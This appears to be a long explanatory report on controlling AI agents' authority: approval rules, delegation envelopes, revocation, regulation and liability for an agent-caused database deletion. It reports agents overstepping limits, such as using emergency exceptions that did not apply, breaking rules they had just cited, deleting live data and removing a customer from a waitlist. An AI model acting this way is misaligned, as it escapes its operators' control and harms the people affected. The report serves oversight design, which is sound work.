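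The extra pressure had its largest effect, 22.3 percentage points, on tasks that tempted agents to bypass an approval or review, for example through an emergency path. Lee and colleagues also had a model examine 178 violations that occurred only under pressure. Most commonly, in 52 cases, the agent used an exception option after the normal route failed. One such agent noted that the option was for re-sending payments a bank had returned, which didn't apply, and used it anyway.

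In 98.3% of the cases where an agent under pressure broke a rule from a document, it had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool, so ignorance explains few of these violations. When the rule was in the user's own instruction, the violation rate under the same pressure fell to 8.5%. For rules in documents, violation rates ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. Every scenario forced a conflict between the task and the rule, so these rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The study also left out the leading closed models.

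An approval rule with an exception for emergencies gives little protection if the agent itself can declare the emergency. The shop's database service could check its own measurements and accept unapproved commands only after orders have failed for five minutes. It should permit only a few such commands, such as restarting a server or doubling the size of a disk, and alert the engineer on duty at the same time. Deletion should still require approval, because a review the next morning would come too late to prevent the damage. Permitting only a few commands also limits what attackers could gain by causing an outage to bypass approval.

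A system should normally refuse an action if it can't verify the agent's authority, according to Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The draft allows exceptions where refusal would do more harm than continuing, such as emergency access, but only if someone has explicitly designed and justified them.

### Delegation envelopes

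The list of emergency commands is a form of standing authority, which is permission given in advance for a class of actions. AP2's open mandates do the same for purchases. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, a paper from April, offer a general account. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that satisfy four conditions:

- **Meaning:** the action is what the user asked for.
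- **Evidence:** it rests on sources that the organisation accepts, such as the current policy and not last year's.
- **Procedure:** it uses permitted tools and steps.
- **Authority:** the agent's role allows it.

The agent can take an action on its own if it is inside the envelope, but asks first if it is at the boundary. If the action is outside the envelope, the agent must escalate to someone with authority or not take it. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks first if the increase is close to $200, and it can't change an international trip without approval. For the shop, doubling the disk could be inside the envelope, tripling it at the boundary, and deleting the table outside.

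At night, when nobody is there to give approval, the agent has to treat actions that need approval as forbidden. Claude Code's setting for unattended work does this by denying any tool call that a user's rule marks as "ask". So the same written permissions allow less at night than during the day, unless the company pays someone to be on call.

It also matters where the company records the limits. Anthropic warns that if a user tells Claude Code "don't push" in conversation, the automated reviewer can lose that instruction when the software condenses a long transcript. A formal deny rule isn't lost this way. Long unattended jobs are the most likely to produce transcripts that get condensed, so their limits belong in deny rules.

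### When the agent isn't sure

Software often can't be certain that the four conditions hold. An instruction to "clear the old logs" might refer to either of two tables, for example. Armesto and Kolb therefore propose a risk-sensitive rule. The agent may act only if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises.

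The paper gives no numerical thresholds, but suppose the shop sets 0.90 for restarting a server and 0.999 for deleting a table. If the estimated probability that all four conditions hold is 0.97 for both actions, the agent may restart the server but not delete the table. Even 0.97 is hard to reach. If the conditions were independent and each had a probability of 0.99, the combined probability would be about 0.961. To reach 0.999, each would need a probability of about 0.99975.

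Each of these thresholds implies a ratio of harm to benefit. Suppose an authorised action brings a benefit B, an unauthorised one causes a loss L, and doing nothing has a value of zero. If the action is authorised with probability p, acting has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L / (L + B). A threshold of 0.90 therefore makes sense if an unauthorised restart would do nine times as much harm as an authorised one would do good, and a threshold of 0.999 makes sense if it would do 999 times as much.

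During an outage, doing nothing does cause harm, so a successful action is worth more. If the outage made the deletion ten times as valuable, the threshold would fall from 0.999 to about 0.990, and an estimate of 0.97 would still be too low. The paper's rule doesn't account for this because its threshold depends only on severity. A company could add separate thresholds for outages, but it should choose them in advance, because a threshold doesn't really limit an agent that can lower it.

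Armesto and Kolb leave the thresholds to the organisation's policy. The person responsible for the data is better placed to set them than a team that wants the agent to complete more jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. This is realistic for restarts, because about 30 comparable decisions without an unauthorised action would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the agent avoids such actions at least 90% of the time. Showing 99.9% for table deletions would take about 3,000, more than the shop will ever make. The highest thresholds apply to rare actions with the least evidence, so a ban on unattended deletions is probably better than a precise-looking number.

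The shop also has to check whether the estimates are accurate. Among 1,000 actions rated 0.97 likely to be authorised, about 30 should be unauthorised. If an audit finds 100, the estimates are too high. The shop can't rely on the agent's own estimate, just as it can't rely on an agent's claim to be sure. An accurate estimate helps only if the executor enforces the threshold, since many agents in *Unfinished-Bench* wrote down the rule before breaking it.

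Armesto and Kolb accept that such measures can be inaccurate or open to manipulation. They suggest rewording an instruction without changing its meaning and checking whether the envelope stays the same. If "restart the server" and "reboot the machine" lead to different permissions, the estimate depends too much on phrasing. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Both are executives at a software company and use its products as illustrations.

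### Permission that outlives its reasons

Standing authority can be valid when granted but out of date by the time an agent uses it. Bucci observes that renewing an access token at 3 a.m. does not renew the purpose for which someone started the job at 9 a.m. Shajari cites an example from the security organisation OWASP in which a procurement agent is authorised to make a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with the old authorisation. A digest check wouldn't catch this, just as it wouldn't catch the invoice from the blocklisted supplier.

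Shajari proposes giving each version of an agent's authority an "epoch" number. Suppose a trading agent places an order in a queue during epoch 41. New evidence about market conditions then reduces the agent's limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the executor, it still carries the old number, so the executor rejects the order and the agent has to request authorisation again. The number changes only when the agent's authority changes, so other updates don't interrupt the agent's work.

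The idea worked in Shajari's tests, which used a simulated trading system and a local checkpoint in front of a simulated broker. But the executor can reject an old authorisation only if the change has been entered in the system. If a manager tells the team that the shop has stopped buying from a supplier, but nobody enters this, the epoch stays the same.

An agent can also keep running after its owner leaves the company. Suppose Maria sets up an agent that sends weekly sales figures to a supplier. She leaves, and the supplier's contract ends a month later. The agent keeps sending the figures because its credential still works and nobody else remembers the agent exists. Bucci calls it "ghost execution" when valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended.

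The usual control is an expiry date. Bucci considers this limit useful but argues that authority should end as soon as its justification does, even if that is before the expiry date. The shop could also give every agent a named owner and a deputy, and suspend the agent when the staff directory shows that the owner has left. However, a deputy who receives 40 agents on Maria's last day may simply renew them all. Closing Maria's account stops the reports if the agent runs under it, but might also stop the nightly backups. If the agent has its own account, closing hers may have no effect on it.

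Bucci would go further and have systems check whether the person behind an agent can still direct it. The draft distinguishes five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. Someone who is asleep is temporarily unavailable, so their earlier instructions remain in force. If they become unresponsive, authority passes to a person they chose beforehand. Telling these states apart is difficult. The draft suggests looking at presence, responsiveness and usual behaviour, which would mean monitoring people closely. It leaves open who has the authority to decide which state applies.

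### Authority passed on and added up

Agents often give parts of a job to other agents. The main safeguard is attenuation: each agent can pass on only authority it holds, and preferably less. The shop's night agent, which may read logs and restart servers, could start a helper that may only read the logs. Some credential formats, including ZCAP and UCAN, enforce the limit on passing authority. According to Bucci, banning delegation altogether can backfire because agents would then share their full credentials.

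Attenuation doesn't control what a helper can do by combining permissions from different sources. If the helper can already send email, giving it permission to read logs also lets it email those logs to an outsider. Attenuation also doesn't preserve the purpose of a task, which can get lost as one agent describes the task to the next.

Claude Code's automated reviewer checks a helper agent's task before it starts, then each of its actions, and finally its work and report. If the reviewer flags the report, the main agent still receives it, with a warning. The Singapore Consensus assigns oversight of the whole chain of agents to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. That responsibility is clear inside one company, but there may be no single coordinator when agents pass work between companies.

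Even a single agent can reach a forbidden result through permitted steps, for example by splitting a large deletion into small batches. Armesto and Kolb therefore require each step to be inside the envelope and the whole sequence to satisfy further rules on matters such as cumulative risk, the order of steps and separation of duties. Uncertainty also accumulates across steps. If each of 20 independent steps has a 99% chance of being authorised, the chance that all of them are is only about 82%.

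Somebody has to write the rules for sequences of actions, and the executor needs a record of the earlier steps. This is manageable when a release passes through one deployment service, but much harder when one agent copies customer data on Monday and another makes the folder public on Thursday through a different service. Shajari leaves dangerous combinations of actions by several agents to future work.

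### Revoking authority while work is running

Suppose the engineer on duty wakes at 03:20, sees something alarming and withdraws the night agent's authority. A deletion may still happen at 03:25, even though the control panel has confirmed the cancellation, the agent's process has ended and its token no longer works.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains how an agent's work can continue after its authorization is cancelled. Before the cancellation, the agent may have put a message in another service's queue or reserved something with an outside provider. The service or provider has already accepted the work and may not check the original token again. The agent may also have obtained a second credential or given part of the job to a helper.

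One proposal is to withdraw authority in two steps. First, a central record retires the authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each executor then puts up a "fence" that blocks any later action that depends on the retired authority. The executors also account for messages in transit, because two services can both report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. If a shared helper is also working for someone else, that work can continue under the other person's authority.

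In the tests, the executor still allowed an already scheduled action after cancellation alone, or when the authority was retired without the fences. It rejected the action, even after a restart, when the authority was retired and the fences were in place. The tests were small and didn't involve real outside providers.

The method works only for executors that the company knows about and that support it. If a provider offers no way to check, block or wait out pending work, the system reports the result as "indeterminate" rather than successful. The engineer then knows that the work may still run, but may have to telephone the provider to stop it. Credentials that expire after a few minutes unless renewed reduce the problem, but they don't stop work that a provider has already accepted. Revocation doesn't undo completed actions either, so if the deletion ran at 03:19, the engineer needs a backup.

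## Which rules already require human approval, and who answers for the damage?

After a deletion like the one at 03:19, an auditor, a regulator or a customer may ask who approved it. Several sets of rules already require approval for changes to live systems. Most are older than AI agents and apply the same way whether a person or a program makes the change.

### Change-control rules

Contracts with banks and card companies, not a statute, require a shop that accepts payment cards to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Changes to production systems must follow a procedure that includes "Documented change approval by authorized parties", according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, which reproduces the standard's wording.

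The requirement doesn't state that the party must be a person. But a program has only the authority that someone gave it, so an assessor would probably ask who let the software approve changes, and within what limits. A manager's written rule that routine updates may go live after passing certain tests might be enough. The shop would also need a record linking each update to that rule, because assessors look at individual changes. Stanford University IT, which has to meet the same standard, expects documented approval for each change in the sample. A separate PCI DSS requirement for code that a company writes itself permits automated review. If people do the review, it must be done by someone other than the author, and management must approve the code before release.

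Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which are also binding. Its Article 17, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and carry them out.

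A "function" is probably a part of the organisation, such as a risk team, so the article doesn't clearly rule out approval by software. It does make it hard for one team to run both the coding agent and the model that approves the agent's work. A bank would be better placed if its risk team chose the reviewing model, wrote its instructions and could switch it off. Even then, if the agent and the reviewer were copies of the same model, a supervisor could ask how independent they are. Article 17 lets firms assess and approve emergency changes after making them.

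Federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. For most private companies it is voluntary unless a contract requires it. The US Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) builds the controls into the department's own rules. The control on changes, listed in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to "approve or disapprove" changes "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses".

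An AI reviewer can easily write a paragraph that looks like explicit consideration. CM-3 doesn't name an approver, so the organisation and its assessors decide whether that paragraph counts. NIST's discussion of the control, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3 Mappings*, mentions boards that review and approve changes, but only as an example. Dual authorisation, another control in the catalogue, is harder to automate because it relies on two qualified individuals.

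SP 800-53 also has an optional requirement, missing from many approval schemes, that software "inhibit change until necessary approvals are received", as worded in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*. A deployment service that refuses unapproved releases would meet this requirement, but a rule in an agent's prompt would not.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies listed in the US. Section 404 makes management responsible for "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting". It doesn't mention software changes, but auditors check change approvals for systems that produce financial figures, because a bad change to the invoicing software could misstate a company's revenue. An older US statute requires reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". The word "general" leaves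 room for standing rules, so software could probably approve a routine change under one. But the chief executive and the finance chief must certify the company's controls personally rather than through software, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

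Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. The closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it may be enough for someone to watch and be able to press a stop button. But a stop button is of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the provider of a high-risk agent capable of such a deletion would presumably have to add a delay or an approval step.

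None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The embedded systems include AI in medical devices and machinery.

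An agent that deploys code or signs contracts isn't high-risk merely for doing so. The classification depends mostly on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, rather than on how much it can do alone or how expensive its mistakes are. These examples show how the line might fall:

| What the agent is for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing code for an online shop | No | The Act doesn't list this purpose |
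| Accepting a supplier's terms | No | The same |
| Ranking job applicants, then signing the contract with the winner | Yes | Recruitment is on the list, whoever signs |
| Deciding whether a person gets a loan | Yes, in most cases | Creditworthiness is on the list |
| Adjusting a system that guards against dangerous water pressure | Probably | It may be a safety component of critical infrastructure |
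| Installing security patches at a power company | Probably not | The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |

The last two rows are the most relevant to agents that change systems. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself from harm, so an agent that updates a water company's billing software isn't one. If the company puts a general coding agent in charge of pressure alarms, it may have changed the agent's purpose. Under Article 25, the company would then count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and the final version could change some of these classifications.

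An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can also require human involvement. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An agent that rejects loan applications can fall under this rule. European data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement, so an employee who approves every rejection without real influence over the result would probably not satisfy them.

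### What governments advise

The most specific official statements about approving agents' actions are advice, not law. Singapore launched a framework for agents in January 2026, which the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents as guidance. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and comes from the country's media and technology regulator. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

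- **High stakes:** editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare, or anything that may create liability. Signing a contract would often qualify.
- **Irreversible actions:** permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour:** for example, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by the user:** such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

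The person can approve or reject a simple action. IMDA suggests letting them edit a complicated plan, and the organisation can require a written justification for a high-risk action. If the approvers are unreachable, the default should be to deny the action.

The May version added advice on detecting automation bias, such as tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate is weak evidence of automation bias by itself, since most requests are harmless. A very short response time is probably a better warning sign, because a reviewer can't read a long diff in two seconds.

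One of the framework's case studies describes a compromise in Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks for approval again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, for instance that a backup command only reads the database. This should help people who can't read the command, but they have to rely on the explanation.

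The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote it, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. Taken literally, the advice would keep agents away from most production databases and important contracts. But the guidance also gives detailed advice on high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

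The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. People should approve actions where an error would do serious damage, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person reviews them. In the agencies' example, an insider tells a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it also deletes logs that investigators may need as evidence.

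The agencies suggest that several agents should agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve those with high stakes. Agreement is less reassuring if the agents run on the same model, because they may all misread an instruction in the same way.

In August, after ABC News reported on an agent that booked gym classes, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep a person involved. Without the user's explicit approval, the agent had reserved places earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. An approval prompt might have prevented this, but only if the user had objected to jumping the queue. The other customer would have had no say, so the gym's booking system was the better place to stop it.

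NIST's work on approval is at an earlier stage. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's for "human-in-the-loop" authorisations, and how to trace the agent's actions back to a human decision. They list agents in software deployment pipelines as a possible test case. They mostly ask the public for ideas, although IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes the paper as detailing best practices. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.

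The project initially leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it may help the shop control its own agents before it helps a supplier decide whether to trust them.

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which agents act on their own. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the practices are voluntary. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though companies using agents can apply them too. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If an attacker's hidden text caused the action, the agencies treat it as instructed. So the deletion at PocketOS would probably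 qualify, but an identical deletion caused by prompt injection would not.

Voluntary advice can still have legal consequences. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what security agencies recommended at the time. A company that let an agent delete critical records without approval would have to explain why it ignored the advice of six agencies.

### Who pays for a deleted database?

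Suppose the shop's agent asks to delete a table of "old test data", Maria approves, and the table turns out to hold live orders. The hosting company's software deletes the backups along with it. The shop loses $200,000 through missed sales, refunds and the work of rebuilding its records. Each party has something to answer for, and a defence:

| Party | Argument for making it pay | Its likely defence |
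|---|---|---|
| The shop | It let an agent delete production data and kept no separate backup | It relied on the safeguards its suppliers advertised |
| The agent's supplier | Its agent misdescribed the table, and its guardrails missed the command | The shop chose the permissions and accepted the terms of use |
| The hosting company | One command removed the data and every backup at once | The command was valid and came with the customer's own token |
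| Maria | She approved without checking the table | The request was wrong, and she had no reason to doubt it |

Customers will normally turn to the shop first, because their contract is with the shop. If the shop took money for orders it can no longer identify, it still owes the goods or a refund, and blaming the agent is unlikely to help. In the EU, accidentally destroying customers' personal data is also a data breach under the GDPR, and the shop may have to report it to the regulator within 72 hours.

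The shop can then try to recover its loss from its suppliers, first under its contracts with them. Standard terms for software and hosting commonly exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap any other liability at the fees paid over the past year. If the shop pays $200 a month for the agent and $1,000 a month for hosting, the two caps total $14,400. Even if both suppliers paid up to their caps, the shop would bear $185,600, about 93% of the loss.

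Courts don't always enforce such caps. Under English law, a business that uses its standard terms to limit liability for negligence usually has to show that the limit is reasonable. In many US states, a cap doesn't protect a company from its own gross negligence. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small shop usually can't. IMDA advises organisations to settle duties such as security and performance guarantees in the contract, and to reconsider using the agent if the gaps are too big to accept.

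Negligence is the usual alternative to a contract claim. The shop would have to show that the supplier owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. Proving such a loss is a serious obstacle, because many courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses and expect businesses to rely on their contracts instead. Courts have also disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

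What counts as reasonable care depends partly on the cost of a precaution. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a party is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a separate backup costs the shop $1,200 a year and would have avoided $150,000 of the damage. With a 2% yearly chance of such a deletion, P × L is $3,000, so going without the backup looks careless. Courts rarely have numbers this neat, but they do weigh the same things.

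The shop's carelessness also matters when the shop sues, because many courts reduce a claimant's compensation in proportion to its share of the fault. Some US states give nothing to a claimant who is mostly to blame.

The same calculation could apply to whether the hosting company should have delayed deletions. In the PocketOS case, Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, which would help a claimant argue that a delay for the API was cheap and practical. Railway later extended the delay to the API, but that would help the claimant less, because US federal courts generally don't accept a repair made after the harm as proof of negligence. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make repairs.

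Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been negligent. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers can't exclude this liability in their terms. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products sold after that date. But only individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if nobody used it for professional purposes. If a defective agent deletes someone's family photos, that person might therefore have a claim, but the shop would have none for its order database. In the US, courts disagree about whether software is a product, and they usually leave financial losses between businesses to contract law.

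Maria is unlikely to pay much of the damage. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes their employees make in their work. Whether an employer can then recover the money from the employee depends on the country. German courts usually make employees pay nothing for slight negligence and a share of the damage for ordinary negligence, but often make them pay all of it for gross negligence. California law requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs. But Maria could still lose her job, and her signature is probably the clearest evidence in the file.

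### The approver's responsibility

Critics of human approval worry about this prospect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. The person has little control over the system but is the human nearest to the accident.

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. An employee was at the wheel to take over if necessary, but accident investigators found that she had been watching a video on her phone. They also criticised Uber for its weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. Uber had designed a job in which inattention was likely, and some months before the crash it had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, while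 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Approval prompts create a similar job. In Anthropic's test, 86% of the professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If most people in Maria's position would have approved the deletion, her approval is weak evidence that she was unusually careless and much better evidence that the shop relied on a poor safeguard. A company might even prefer a poor safeguard if an easy click moves the blame from the people who configured the system to the person who answered the prompt.

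The usual argument for a named approver is that someone has to be accountable, and without a named person nobody will be. IMDA warns that responsibility can become diffuse when several companies and teams share an agent's work. The agent's supplier can blame the permissions, the engineers can blame the model, and the managers can say nobody told them. A named approver has a reason to read the request, ideally has the power to refuse it, and can later explain what they saw. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly.

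Both sides have a point, partly because "accountable" can mean having to explain a decision or having to bear its consequences. It is reasonable to ask Maria why she approved the deletion, but much less reasonable to punish her if the request was misleading and her manager expected an answer within a minute. She should bear serious consequences only if she had accurate information, enough time and real freedom to say no, and failed to use them.

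The person who designed the approval step should also be named, since they can change the display, the number of prompts or the agent's permissions, and Maria usually can't. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility this way for an agent that drafts reports. The staff who use a draft check and approve it, but a separate "use case owner" remains accountable for whether human oversight is adequate. DORA goes further for financial firms by making the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, so a bank's board can't satisfy its supervisor by blaming the engineer who gave the approval.

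Good records can protect approvers as well as incriminate them. If the log contains only Maria's name and the time, an investigator may conclude that she made the mistake alone. If it also contains the exact screen she saw, the agent's false description and the 140 other requests she answered that day, the investigator can judge whether anyone could have done better.
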